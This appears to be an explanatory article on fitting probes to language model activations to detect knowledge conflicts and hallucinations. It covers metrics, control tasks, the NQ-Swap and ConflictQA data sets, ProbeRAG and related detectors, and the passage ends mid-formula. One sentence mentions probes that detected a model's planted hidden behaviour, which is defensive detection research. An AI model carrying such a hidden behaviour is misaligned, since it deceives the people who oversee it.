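# Probing language models for knowledge conflicts and hallucination

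## Hidden states, probes and how they are scored

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the internal activations of a neural network, while the network stays frozen. Researchers began fitting such classifiers around 2015 to find out what word representations encoded about grammar and meaning (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). With large language models, the aims have become more practical. A probe can detect when a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training (a knowledge conflict), or when the model's output is false or not supported by the supplied text (a hallucination).

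A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost nothing to the running time and needs no second query. But it requires access to those activations, which companies selling closed models do not give. Almost all the published evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, mostly with 2 to 40 billion parameters.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between token positions by computing, at each position, a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) block then transforms the vector at each position separately. After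 the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all layers communicate. Write h for the running vector at one token position as it enters a layer. In the standard pre-norm form, the layer does this:

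a = Attention(LN(h)), then h′ = h + a

m = MLP(LN(h′)), then h_new = h′ + m

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. (Attention also uses the normalised vectors at earlier positions, which the notation omits.) "Pre-norm" means each block gets a normalised copy of the running vector, while the running vector is not normalised. Early transformers normalised after the addition instead, and some recent ones also normalise each block's output, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025).

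Studies take up to three vectors from each layer: the hidden state h_new, the attention output a and the MLP output m. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) fits separate probes to all three. (Its printed formula normalises the running vector itself, which is not the pre-norm form and looks like a notation error.) The hidden state is the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far, so a signal that appears at layer 10 can still be there at layer 20. The attention output at layer 20 is only what that block's attention adds.

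Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and a running vector of 2,048 numbers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) stored this vector at the last token of the prompt, once before the first layer and once after each layer, which gives 29 vectors for every question. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can hold information from the whole prompt, though studies differ on which layer and token to use. Software conventions also affect what is stored. In Kazei's data, the entry for layer 28 had already gone through the model's final normalisation, unlike the raw residual stream in which Kazei intervened.

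### Fitting a probe

The commonest probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector x by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the activation has only two entries, x = (1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w·x + b = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and sigmoid(1) = 0.73. If label 1 stands for "conflict", the probe gives this case a 73% chance of being a conflict.

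Training picks the w and b that minimise the average cross-entropy loss over N labelled examples:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the true label, 0 or 1. If the example above is a conflict, its loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If it is not, the prediction is wrong and the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Gradient descent changes w by an amount proportional to (y − p)x, and b by the same multiple of (y − p). With y = 1 and a step size of 1, the weights move to about (2.27, −0.87) and b to −0.23, which raises the score for this example from 0.73 to 0.83. Most software also adds a penalty on large weights.

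Real activations have thousands of entries, which makes overfitting easy. With 784 examples and 2,048 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually reproduce any labelling of its training data, even a meaningless one, so only scores on held-out examples are informative. Kazei standardised each dimension, reduced the vector to 16 dimensions with principal component analysis, and then fitted the logistic regression. Each round of cross-validation fitted all of these steps on the training portion alone. Standardising also helps a fixed penalty on the weights have a similar effect at different depths, because hidden states in pre-norm models can grow very quickly from layer to layer, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* notes.

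A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary through the activation space. An MLP probe adds a small hidden layer with a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so its boundary can bend. For example, suppose entry x₁ of the activation vector is 1 if the model remembers the answer "Paris" and 0 otherwise, and entry x₂ is 1 if the passage gives "Paris" and 0 otherwise. A conflict exists when exactly one of them is 1. No straight line separates the conflict cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Two hidden units are enough to separate them, because ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is 1 for a conflict and 0 otherwise.

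But in that toy case, the activations held two answers and no sign that they disagreed, so the MLP probe made the comparison itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, warn that when only a complex probe succeeds, the property may be encoded nonlinearly in the activations, or the probe may be computing it. They advise starting with simple probes. Belinkov cites Pimentel and colleagues, who argue instead that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. For someone who only wants a reliable detector, the held-out score matters more than where the comparison happens.

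### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

Take six answers, three of them hallucinations. A probe scores the hallucinations 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the sound answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at a chosen threshold. If scores above 0.5 count as hallucinations, the probe misses the hallucination scored 0.4 and gets the other five cases right, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83.

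F1 measures performance on one class at a time. It combines precision P (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall R (the share of real cases that the probe flags) as 2PR/(P + R). For hallucinations, precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.80. For sound answers, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/3, so F1 is 0.86. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.83, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

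AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Pairing each of the three hallucinations here with each of the three sound answers gives 9 pairs. The hallucinations at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all three sound answers, while the one at 0.4 scores higher than those at 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.5. The hallucination therefore scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5.

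Accuracy misleads when one class is much larger. If 90 of 100 answers are sound, a classifier that calls everything sound is 90% accurate and catches nothing:

| Measure | Score of "always sound" on 90 sound answers and 10 hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 0.50 |

Real data sets are imbalanced in this way. In one of Kazei's tests, Qwen3-1.7B had refused 147 questions and answered 402 wrongly, so always guessing "wrong" would have been right 73.2% of the time. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.874 and its AUROC of 0.944 are more informative than plain accuracy here. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2026) uses an extreme case for testing, a version of the multilingual data set Mu-SHROOM in which all 2,401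 items are hallucinations. Accuracy on it is the share of items that the probe flags, so a probe that flags everything scores 100%. AUROC is undefined because there are no negatives to pair with the positives.

A probe with an AUROC well above 0.9 can still raise mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, and a threshold catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the 990 sound answers. Of the 108 flagged answers, 99 are false alarms. Some studies, including one by Zhao and colleagues, therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which drops when false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

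### What the labels mean

Parametric knowledge is the information a model can produce from its weights, without help from the prompt. Contextual knowledge is the information in the prompt's text. If a model is asked which country hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics and given no supporting text, it will probably answer "Brazil". Researchers use this closed-book answer to measure the model's parametric knowledge. If the prompt includes a passage that places the Games in Japan, the two sources disagree. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this a context-memory conflict, as distinct from an intra-memory conflict, in which contradictory training data leave the model unstable even without a passage. Conflict probes mostly target context-memory conflicts. The prompt is sometimes the better source, since a recent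 document may correct an outdated fact.

Hallucination also covers two things. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separate them by what the output clashes with:

- A factuality hallucination is false, or impossible to verify, as a statement about the world. Their example is a model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone.
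- A faithfulness hallucination contradicts the supplied text or lacks support in it. In their example, the passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa.

Huang and colleagues also count ignored instructions and faulty logic as failures of faithfulness, but the probes relevant here concern faithfulness to the supplied text.

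The two labels can disagree. When the prompt contains the false Olympics passage, the answer "Japan" is faithful to the passage but wrong, while "Brazil" is true but unfaithful. A probe trained on one kind of label therefore can't be expected to predict the other correctly. The literature doesn't always separate the two. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some work treats the source text as the "fact", which removes the distinction. Comparing two "hallucination detectors" therefore requires checking what their labels recorded.

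### Decodable or used

When a probe scores well on held-out data, the activations contain information that predicts the label, and researchers call the labeled property decodable. The model may not use that property when it produces its answer. The probe is trained separately from the model, and, as Belinkov points out, nothing in the procedure connects what the probe finds to what the model does.

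Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found evidence that a probe can predict a property that the model does not use. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. A low score also doesn't prove that the property is absent, because it may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract.

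Testing for use requires an intervention. Amnesic probing deletes the probe's direction from the activation and lets the model carry on:

x̃ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

With the earlier numbers, x·w = 1.5 and ‖w‖² = 5, so the edited activation is (1, 0.5) − 0.3 × (2, −1) = (0.4, 0.8). After the edit, every activation has a dot product of zero with w, so the probe returns sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.38 for every input. If the model's behaviour changes a lot, it was probably relying on what the edit removed. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that deleting a highly decodable property does not always reduce the model's performance much. The test is not conclusive, because the model may hold the same information in another form elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note.

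A claim that a model "knows" its passage is wrong and acts on that knowledge needs causal evidence, but a detector does not. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that detected a model's planted hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, without any account of the mechanism. However, the feature a detector picks up must stay tied to the label. If that feature is only a correlate, the detector's score can fall sharply on new data.

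### Random-label controls

A high score may also reflect the probe's capacity to memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the classic check for this, using ELMo, a language model that predates today's large ones. The main task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, with 45 possible tags. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" had the same tag wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only do so by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

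| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. The control shows that the large MLP could have got most of its score by memorising words, and that shrinking its hidden layer removes much of this ability with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably help. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers, because the first was slightly more accurate (97.2 against 96.6) but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

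One criticism of this method is that a high control score need not come from the probe's own capacity to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random tags, although other tests had suggested it had little capacity to learn a task by itself. The paper suggests that random tags may still be recoverable from the representation. A vector that identifies its word contains everything needed to look up the word's tag.

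Control tasks are harder to use for conflicts and hallucinations. Belinkov observes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A probe can do well on a control task by memorising each word's random label, because a word like "dog" appears in both the training and the test data. A question in a hallucination data set usually appears only once, so if each question is given its own random label, every probe will score at chance on held-out questions, however much it can memorise.

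Later work has adapted the control by assigning random labels to a feature that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Success was more common for states from early in the chain, so a probe could have done well just by distinguishing early states from late ones. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot account for the whole signal. Shuffling labels across all examples is a weaker test because it would not reveal whether a probe relies on a correlate such as the question's topic. To detect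 that, studies need a prompt-only baseline, which is a classifier given the question's text but no activations.

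## Detecting a conflict between the model's memory and the supplied text

To fit a probe for context-memory conflicts, researchers need prompts that contain a conflict and matching prompts that do not. Zhao and colleagues build both from an instance with five parts: a question (q), the answer the model remembers (a_M), a passage that supports this answer (e_M), a passage that contradicts it (e_C), and the answer that follows from the contradicting passage (a_C). The Olympics question gives a simple instance:

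| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| q | Which country hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics? |
| a_M | Brazil |
| e_M | The 2016 Summer Olympics took place in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil, from 5 to 21 August. |
| e_C | The 2016 Summer Olympics took place in Rio de Janeiro, Japan, from 5 to 21 August. |
| a_C | Japan |

Each instance yields two prompts, one pairing the question with e_M (labeled "no conflict") and one pairing it with e_C (labeled "conflict"), so the model sees only one passage at a time. Because every question appears once under each label, a classifier that reads only the question cannot do better than 50%, and a probe that does better must be using information from the passage.

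But the two passages differ in more than one way. The second contradicts the model's memory and also puts Rio de Janeiro in Japan. A model could detect the geographical mismatch without having learned who hosted the 2016 Games.

### Where the passages come from

Most of the probing results below use NQ-Swap, which is based on a method from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). The method starts with Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. It selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, then replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another entity. One example changes the country on which the United States declared war in 1917 from Germany to Taiwan.

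They tried four rules for picking the new entity. In a passage where Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven, corpus substitution replaces him with another answer of the same type from the data set, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant. Popularity substitution uses an entity of the same type with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic, such as John Wayne. Type-swap substitution uses an entity of a different type, such as the United Nations. Alias substitution uses another name for the same entity, such as Simon Peter, which leaves the facts unchanged. Human raters found the answer grammatical in 98% of the original passages, 84% of those with corpus substitutions and 16% of those with type swaps. *AdaCAD* (2024) reports about 4,000 items in NQ-Swap, while Laraspata and colleagues used 4,746 pairs.

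Two later data sets replace this word-level editing with passages written by a language model. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) thought simple entity swaps did not resemble real documents closely enough, so in *Why So Gullible?* they had GPT-4 write the contradicting documents for their data set, Macnoise.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built ConflictQA from each model's own memory. They had the model write a closed-book answer and some background, and used the background as the passage that agrees with its memory. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it.

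The data exclude questions to which the model replied "Unknown" but include those it answered wrongly, because a false belief is also stored in the weights. Including wrong answers matters a great deal for small models. On PopQA, a set of entity questions that supplied part of the data, Llama-2-7B gave a wrong closed-book answer 75.9% of the time. A passage that conflicts with the model's memory can therefore be correct. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, one model answered Martin Ransohoff from memory, while the conflicting passage correctly names Otto Preminger.

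Two further checks removed weak cases. In the first, an entailment model, which classifies whether one text supports another, had to confirm that each passage supported its answer. In the second, the tested model had to repeat its original answer after reading its own background passage. Llama-2-7B failed the second check on 4.7% of PopQA items and Vicuna-33B on 16.6%, which suggests that a single closed-book answer doesn't always reflect a firm memory.

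Other studies set different tests for what counts as remembered. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses prompts that contradict the tested model's completion. If the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", for example, the prompt uses "Italy" instead. *Task Matters* (2025) counts an answer as remembered only if the model gives it for every variation of the prompt. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) keeps only items that all of its tested models repeatedly answer correctly, which makes comparisons between models cleaner but excludes any wrong answers the models remember.

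### The probe on Llama-3-8B

Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers, using NQ-Swap. It went as follows:

1. They collected the model's closed-book answer to each question. They used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same answer.
2. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the agreeing passage and once with the conflicting one. Three worked examples in the prompt showed the format for the answer and stayed the same across experiments.
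3. They recorded the hidden state, the attention output and the MLP output of every layer at the last position of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer.
4. They fitted one logistic regression per layer and activation type, which makes 96 probes for Llama-3-8B. Each had to tell whether an activation came from a prompt with the conflicting passage.
5. They kept the questions in the training and test data separate and repeated the training with 20 random seeds.

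The loss was cross-entropy plus an L1 penalty, λ‖W‖₁, with λ = 0.0003. This penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to push many of them to exactly zero. This limits how many of the 4,096 entries in a Llama-3-8B hidden state the probe can rely on.

Accuracy on the hidden state was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8, peaked at layers 13 to 14, and then fell slightly until the last layer. Accuracy on the attention and MLP outputs followed the same pattern up to the peak, but then fell well below accuracy on the hidden state. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later blocks add no further information about the conflict. The hidden state still carries the earlier signal because it is a running total of the blocks' outputs.

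The probe's low starting accuracy may not be specific to knowledge conflicts. If every prompt ends in the same token, the vector at the last position is identical for both kinds of prompt before the first layer, so no probe could separate them there. Attention first has to bring information from the passage to that position, whether the probe is detecting a conflict or some other property of the passage, such as clumsy editing.

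Zhao and colleagues report 90% accuracy for their detector. In a reproduction presented at a 2025 workshop, Laraspata and colleagues got about 80% at layer 13 with the same model and data set, misclassifying about twice as many prompts. They describe the original result as about 85% and state an L1 penalty twice the original, but neither detail explains the gap. Both detectors' accuracies were well above the 50% that guessing would give on balanced data.

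The model's output also shows some sign of a conflict. Longpre and colleagues found that a fine-tuned T5 model was more confident in its answer when given the original passage than when given the swapped one in 64% to 74% of pairs, depending on the test set. This signal is weaker than the probe's, although the models and tasks differ.

Zhao and colleagues found a curve of the same shape in Llama-2-7B on NQ-Swap, Macnoise and ConflictQA, again with a peak around layers 13 to 14. A companion paper by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, which introduced the SpARE steering method, added Google's Gemma-2-9B. AUROC on NQ-Swap again rose towards the middle layers and then declined, especially for the attention and MLP outputs. These replications show that the pattern isn't peculiar to one model, but because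 they share authors, code and a labelling method, they do little to establish what the probe detects.

Newer work reads the signal during generation instead of once per prompt. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) fits a probe to the hidden state at each generated token, with one class for "no conflict" and three for kinds of conflict. Conflict tokens are very rare in long chains of reasoning, so the training loss gives them extra weight. This design also separates whether a conflict exists in the input from when it affects the reasoning.

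### A clash with memory, or an edited passage?

The labels in NQ-Swap record which passage was in the prompt, not whether the model detected a conflict with its memory. If the model never learned the answer, it has no correct memory for either passage to contradict, yet the swapped passage is still labeled a conflict.

How much this matters depends on whether the researchers removed facts the model didn't know. Zhao and colleagues tested parametric knowledge closed-book but describe no such filter for the probe's data. In the SpARE paper, Zhao and colleagues say the model could answer all 128 questions they held out for worked examples and tuning, but state no such condition for the data used to fit the probe. Laraspata and colleagues used all 4,746 pairs and mention no filter. ConflictQA has the filter built in, but only if the probed model is the one whose memories the data set records.

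A short calculation shows why an unfiltered data set would be a problem. Suppose the model remembers the right answer to a share k of the questions, and a probe responds only to a clash between the passage and a remembered answer. It classifies both prompts correctly for the questions that the model knows. For the others, it has no basis for telling the two passages apart. If the model has no memory of the answer, neither passage clashes with it, and if it has a wrong memory, usually both do. The probe is then right half the time, and its overall accuracy is:

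k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

For the probe to reach 90%, the model would have to know 80% of the answers, and for it to reach 80%, the model would have to know 60%. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, without documents, gave the exact reference answer to only 36.8% of the test questions in an open-domain version of Natural Questions. At that level of knowledge, the probe could reach only 68%. The comparison is rough because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, NQ-Swap includes only questions with entity answers, and Zhao and colleagues may have applied a filter they did not describe. But if the data were unfiltered, the probe was probably using more than conflicts with answers the model could recall.

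The model could have used partial knowledge. Even without a stored answer for whom the United States fought in 1917, it could draw on other parametric knowledge that makes Taiwan an unlikely enemy.

The passage may also contradict itself. Xie and colleagues give an example in which London replaces Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA, but the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. They argue that such incoherence may make the false passage trivial for a model to detect.

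Classifiers can learn to find swapped documents. Hong and colleagues trained one jointly with a T5-based question-answering model. When a quarter of the retrieved documents contained swaps, it detected them with 95.8% precision and 64.8% recall, compared with 32.3% and 51.0% for GPT-3.5 when prompted to do the same task. This shows that the edits leave a signal that can be exploited far better through training than through prompting. It doesn't show whether the trained classifier used only the text, because T5 has parametric knowledge of its own.

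The results on Macnoise and ConflictQA support the memory reading, because their conflicting passages are fluent and contain no word-level swaps. But these data sets introduce another cue. In ConflictQA, the tested model writes the agreeing passage and ChatGPT writes the conflicting one, so for any model other than ChatGPT, a probe could learn to recognise which model wrote the passage. Macnoise has a similar weakness wherever GPT-4 wrote the conflicting document but not the agreeing one. SpARE's steering also provides some evidence for the memory reading, since pushing the model towards its memory weakened the probe's conflict signal although the passage had not changed. That ties the signal to the model's processing, but artificially changing the activations could also disturb a probe that detects edits.

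A better control would vary editing and conflict separately:

| | Agrees with the model's memory | Contradicts the model's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | The model remembers the right answer | The model remembers a wrong answer |
| Edited passage | The edit inserts the model's own wrong answer, or an alias of its right one | The edit inserts some other entity |

Ordinary NQ-Swap training uses only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where editing and conflict always occur together. With the other two cells included, a probe for memory conflicts should flag both cells in the right-hand column, whereas a probe for edited text should flag both cells in the bottom row. The missing cells would be easy to fill, since small models have many wrong memories and Longpre and colleagues' software already makes alias substitutions. For passages written by a language model, the same model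 would have to write both the agreeing and the conflicting versions. None of the conflict probes discussed here was reported with this test.

Real conflicts often come from a newer document that corrects the model's outdated memory, or from misinformation written to be convincing. Neither kind of document contains a swapped entity in an otherwise intact passage, so a probe that only detects such swaps would miss most of these conflicts.

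### ProbeRAG

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbeRAG, a complete retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system with a built-in conflict probe. RAG systems fetch documents and add them to the prompt, and ProbeRAG is designed to make the model follow those documents even when they contradict its memory.

Gao and colleagues first added noise, meaning passages that resemble the question but do not help answer it. This lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 71% to 59%, and replacing entities in the passage to create conflicts lowered it to 56%. They then plotted hidden states for agreeing and conflicting statements in two dimensions. The two kinds formed separate clusters, but noise blurred the boundary. They conclude that the states are linearly separable. However, they drew the plot with t-SNE, a nonlinear method, so it can't establish that a flat boundary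 exists in the original space. The probe in their system is an MLP, which is also nonlinear.

They also measured how far apart the two groups were at different depths, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They describe a clear increase with depth, but the increase is uneven in their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The divergence goes from 0.324 at layer 2 to 0.545 at layer 4, drops to 0.232 at layer 8, and reaches its highest value, 0.655, at layer 32, the deepest layer. Zhao and colleagues, who used a different measure on other models, instead found a peak in the middle layers.

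ProbeRAG filters out noise before it looks for conflicts. GPT-4o splits the retrieved text into statements of one fact each. A small sentence encoder then turns the question and every statement into vectors, and the system keeps the ten statements whose vectors are most similar to the question's.

The system then runs each remaining statement through the frozen language model separately, and a three-layer MLP probe classifies the resulting hidden state. Gao and colleagues trained this probe on 1,000 examples from MQuAKE, a data set for knowledge editing (changing individual facts in a model's weights). They labeled statements of the original facts as agreeing with the model's memory and statements of the edited facts as conflicting with it. If the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the system puts special markers around the statement.

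In the last stage, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model to attend to the marked statements. The loss for this was:

L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ L_Attn

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token. L_Attn is the average of 1 − α_ij, where α_ij is the attention weight from token i to a marked token j. If a later token gives a marked token an attention weight of 0.2, that pair contributes 0.8 to the average. λ was set to 0.1. Larger values kept raising attention to the marked conflict, but performance declined once λ went above 0.3.

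The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers that exactly match the reference. FaithEval and ConFiQA test whether a model follows its context, and the version of SQuAD used here also contains factual conflicts. CANOE is a competing method that also trains the model.

| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, single-step questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model with the full passage | 53.1 | 49.0 | 46.0 |
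| CANOE | 56.3 | 77.7 | 49.7 |
| ProbeRAG without the probe | 47.6 | 86.4 | 44.1 |
| ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 91.7 | 53.3 |

Removing the probe lowered the score most on FaithEval, by almost 17 points. On ConFiQA, where Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned on 13,500 other examples from the same data set, the probe accounts for only about 5 of the 43 points gained over the unmodified model. On SQuAD with Qwen3-8B, the decoding method from *AdaCAD* scored 67.4 and ProbeRAG 55.7, although Gao and colleagues describe ProbeRAG as the best method across all data sets and models.

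In another experiment, more accurate probes led to better answers. With a random probe, F1 on the answers was 60.3, slightly worse than the 61.7 without any probe. A weak probe with 56.4% accuracy raised F1 to 65.7, and the standard probe, with 86.7% accuracy, raised it to 74.4. The accuracy of the flags matters, so the markers do more than draw attention to arbitrary statements.

The edited-passage objection applies here in a slightly different form. Gao and colleagues show the probe one statement at a time, which removes clashes between a swapped entity and the surrounding passage. But MQuAKE's conflicting statements are still the altered ones, and the paper describes no check that the probed model knew each original fact. The probe may therefore have learned which statements look implausible in general. For Llama-3.1, its accuracy was 97.3% on MQuAKE and between 82.2% and 87.5% on the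 three RAG data sets, so only some of what it learned carries over.

ProbeRAG also loses much of the efficiency that makes probes attractive, because it needs a call to GPT-4o or another model to split the text, a separate pass through the language model for the extracted statements, and a final pass to generate the answer. Its training rewards following the passage, so it offers no protection when the passage is false and the model's memory is right.

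### Detectors that compare texts

Some methods detect conflicts without reading activations, so they also work with closed models. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly checks for contradictions between retrieved documents. For each pair of documents, a sentence encoder produces two vectors, and an MLP classifies the pair from these vectors, their absolute difference and their entry-by-entry product. If the MLP's confidence is below 0.7, a language model classifies the pair instead. This combination reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for the MLP alone. A language model that judged every pair reached 95.1%, but the combination cost only 38% as much.

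This method finds disagreements between documents, so it cannot detect when a single retrieved document contradicts the model's memory. To detect that conflict, Wang and colleagues generate one answer with the documents and one without, then ask a language model whether the two disagree. This was 81% accurate on 100 samples. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine two trained text encoders, one for meaning and one for factual consistency, with an estimate of whether the model can answer the question from memory. They report an AUROC of 0.901 on conflict data they built from Wikidata.

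These scores aren't comparable with those for Zhao and colleagues' probe, because the data and the kinds of conflict differ. Comparing the model's answers with and without the passage uses its actual closed-book answer, so the result depends less on how someone edited the passage. But if the model answers from memory despite a conflicting passage, the two answers agree and the comparison misses the conflict. A probe could still detect it, since it reads the activations before the model answers.

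## Telling whether an answer comes from memory or from the text

A perfect conflict probe would flag the false Olympics passage whether the model went on to answer "Japan" or "Brazil". It detects the disagreement, not which side wins. The knowledge source of an answer (whether the model drew it from memory or from the supplied text) is a separate question, and it also arises when nothing conflicts:

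| Passage states | Model answers | Conflict? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan | Yes | Text |
| Japan | Brazil | Yes | Memory |
| Brazil | Brazil | No | The answer doesn't reveal it |
| (no passage) | Brazil | No | Memory |

Most studies work with the first two rows, because there the answer itself provides the label.

### Predicting which source wins

Zhao and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict whether the model's answer would match the passage or the model's memory. They used only prompts with a conflicting passage and excluded the many that led to a third answer. Each probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last position of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On NQ-Swap, the data set of swapped entities, Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 43% of the time and the remembered one 27%.

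The probe's performance rose gradually up to about layer 16, or layer 17 in further tests with Llama-2-7B and Macnoise. The conflict signal peaked earlier, at layers 13 to 14. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after detecting the conflict. That is plausible, but the model may select the source earlier and represent that choice in a form that a linear probe detects less well.

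A question here normally appears under only one label, unlike in the conflict data, so a probe may be able to predict the label from the question alone. If a model tends to answer from memory when the subject is famous, a probe could predict the answer's source just by detecting that the subject is famous.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, looked up how often each subject occurs in The Pile, a large public training corpus. For all four models they tested, subjects were more frequent in The Pile when the model answered from memory than when it followed the prompt.

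Tighidet and colleagues took their data from ParaRel, a collection of facts written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Goodreads, owned by, Amazon). They first had the model complete each statement with no supporting text, and counted whatever it produced as its parametric knowledge, true or not. They then chose the three objects of the same kind to which the model gave the lowest probability. The final prompt puts a false statement containing one of these objects before the unfinished statement, as in "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, continued with "Amazon", which counts as memory. When a similar prompt gave the Kingdom of Hungary's capital as Connecticut, Mistral-7B repeated "Connecticut", which counts as text. They discarded all other answers.

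They fitted linear classifiers to the attention output, the MLP output and the MLP's inner layer at the last token of each of the false object, the repeated subject and the repeated relation. The highest accuracy was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B at layer 15 on the relation, which is also where the prompt ends. As a control, they probed the first token, which comes before the false object and so can't contain information about it. Accuracy there was about 50%.

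That control doesn't rule out the fame problem, because the first token is often only part of a name. The token "Lisa" is little indication of how well known the writer Lisa Appignanesi is. A prompt-only baseline would test this directly, but neither study reports one.

Tighidet and colleagues guarded against a different shortcut. They sorted the relations into eight groups and tested on each group after training on the other seven, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning, say, which countries tend to go with which label. But the groups are uneven (2,815 examples for geography and language, 6 for naming), and the reported average weights them by size. Models mostly followed the false statement, so balancing the classes meant discarding most of the cases where they did. Accuracy sometimes varied with the random choice of which cases to keep, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

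### More concentrated hidden states

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the hidden state also has a different shape depending on the source. They call the property skewness, which usually means asymmetry, but their three measures concern how far a vector's size is concentrated in a few entries. Take two vectors of four entries, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0). Both have a length of 2, but the second has all of it in one place. The Hoyer measure compares the sum of absolute values, ‖x‖₁, with the ordinary length, ‖x‖₂, for a vector with n entries:

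Hoyer(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

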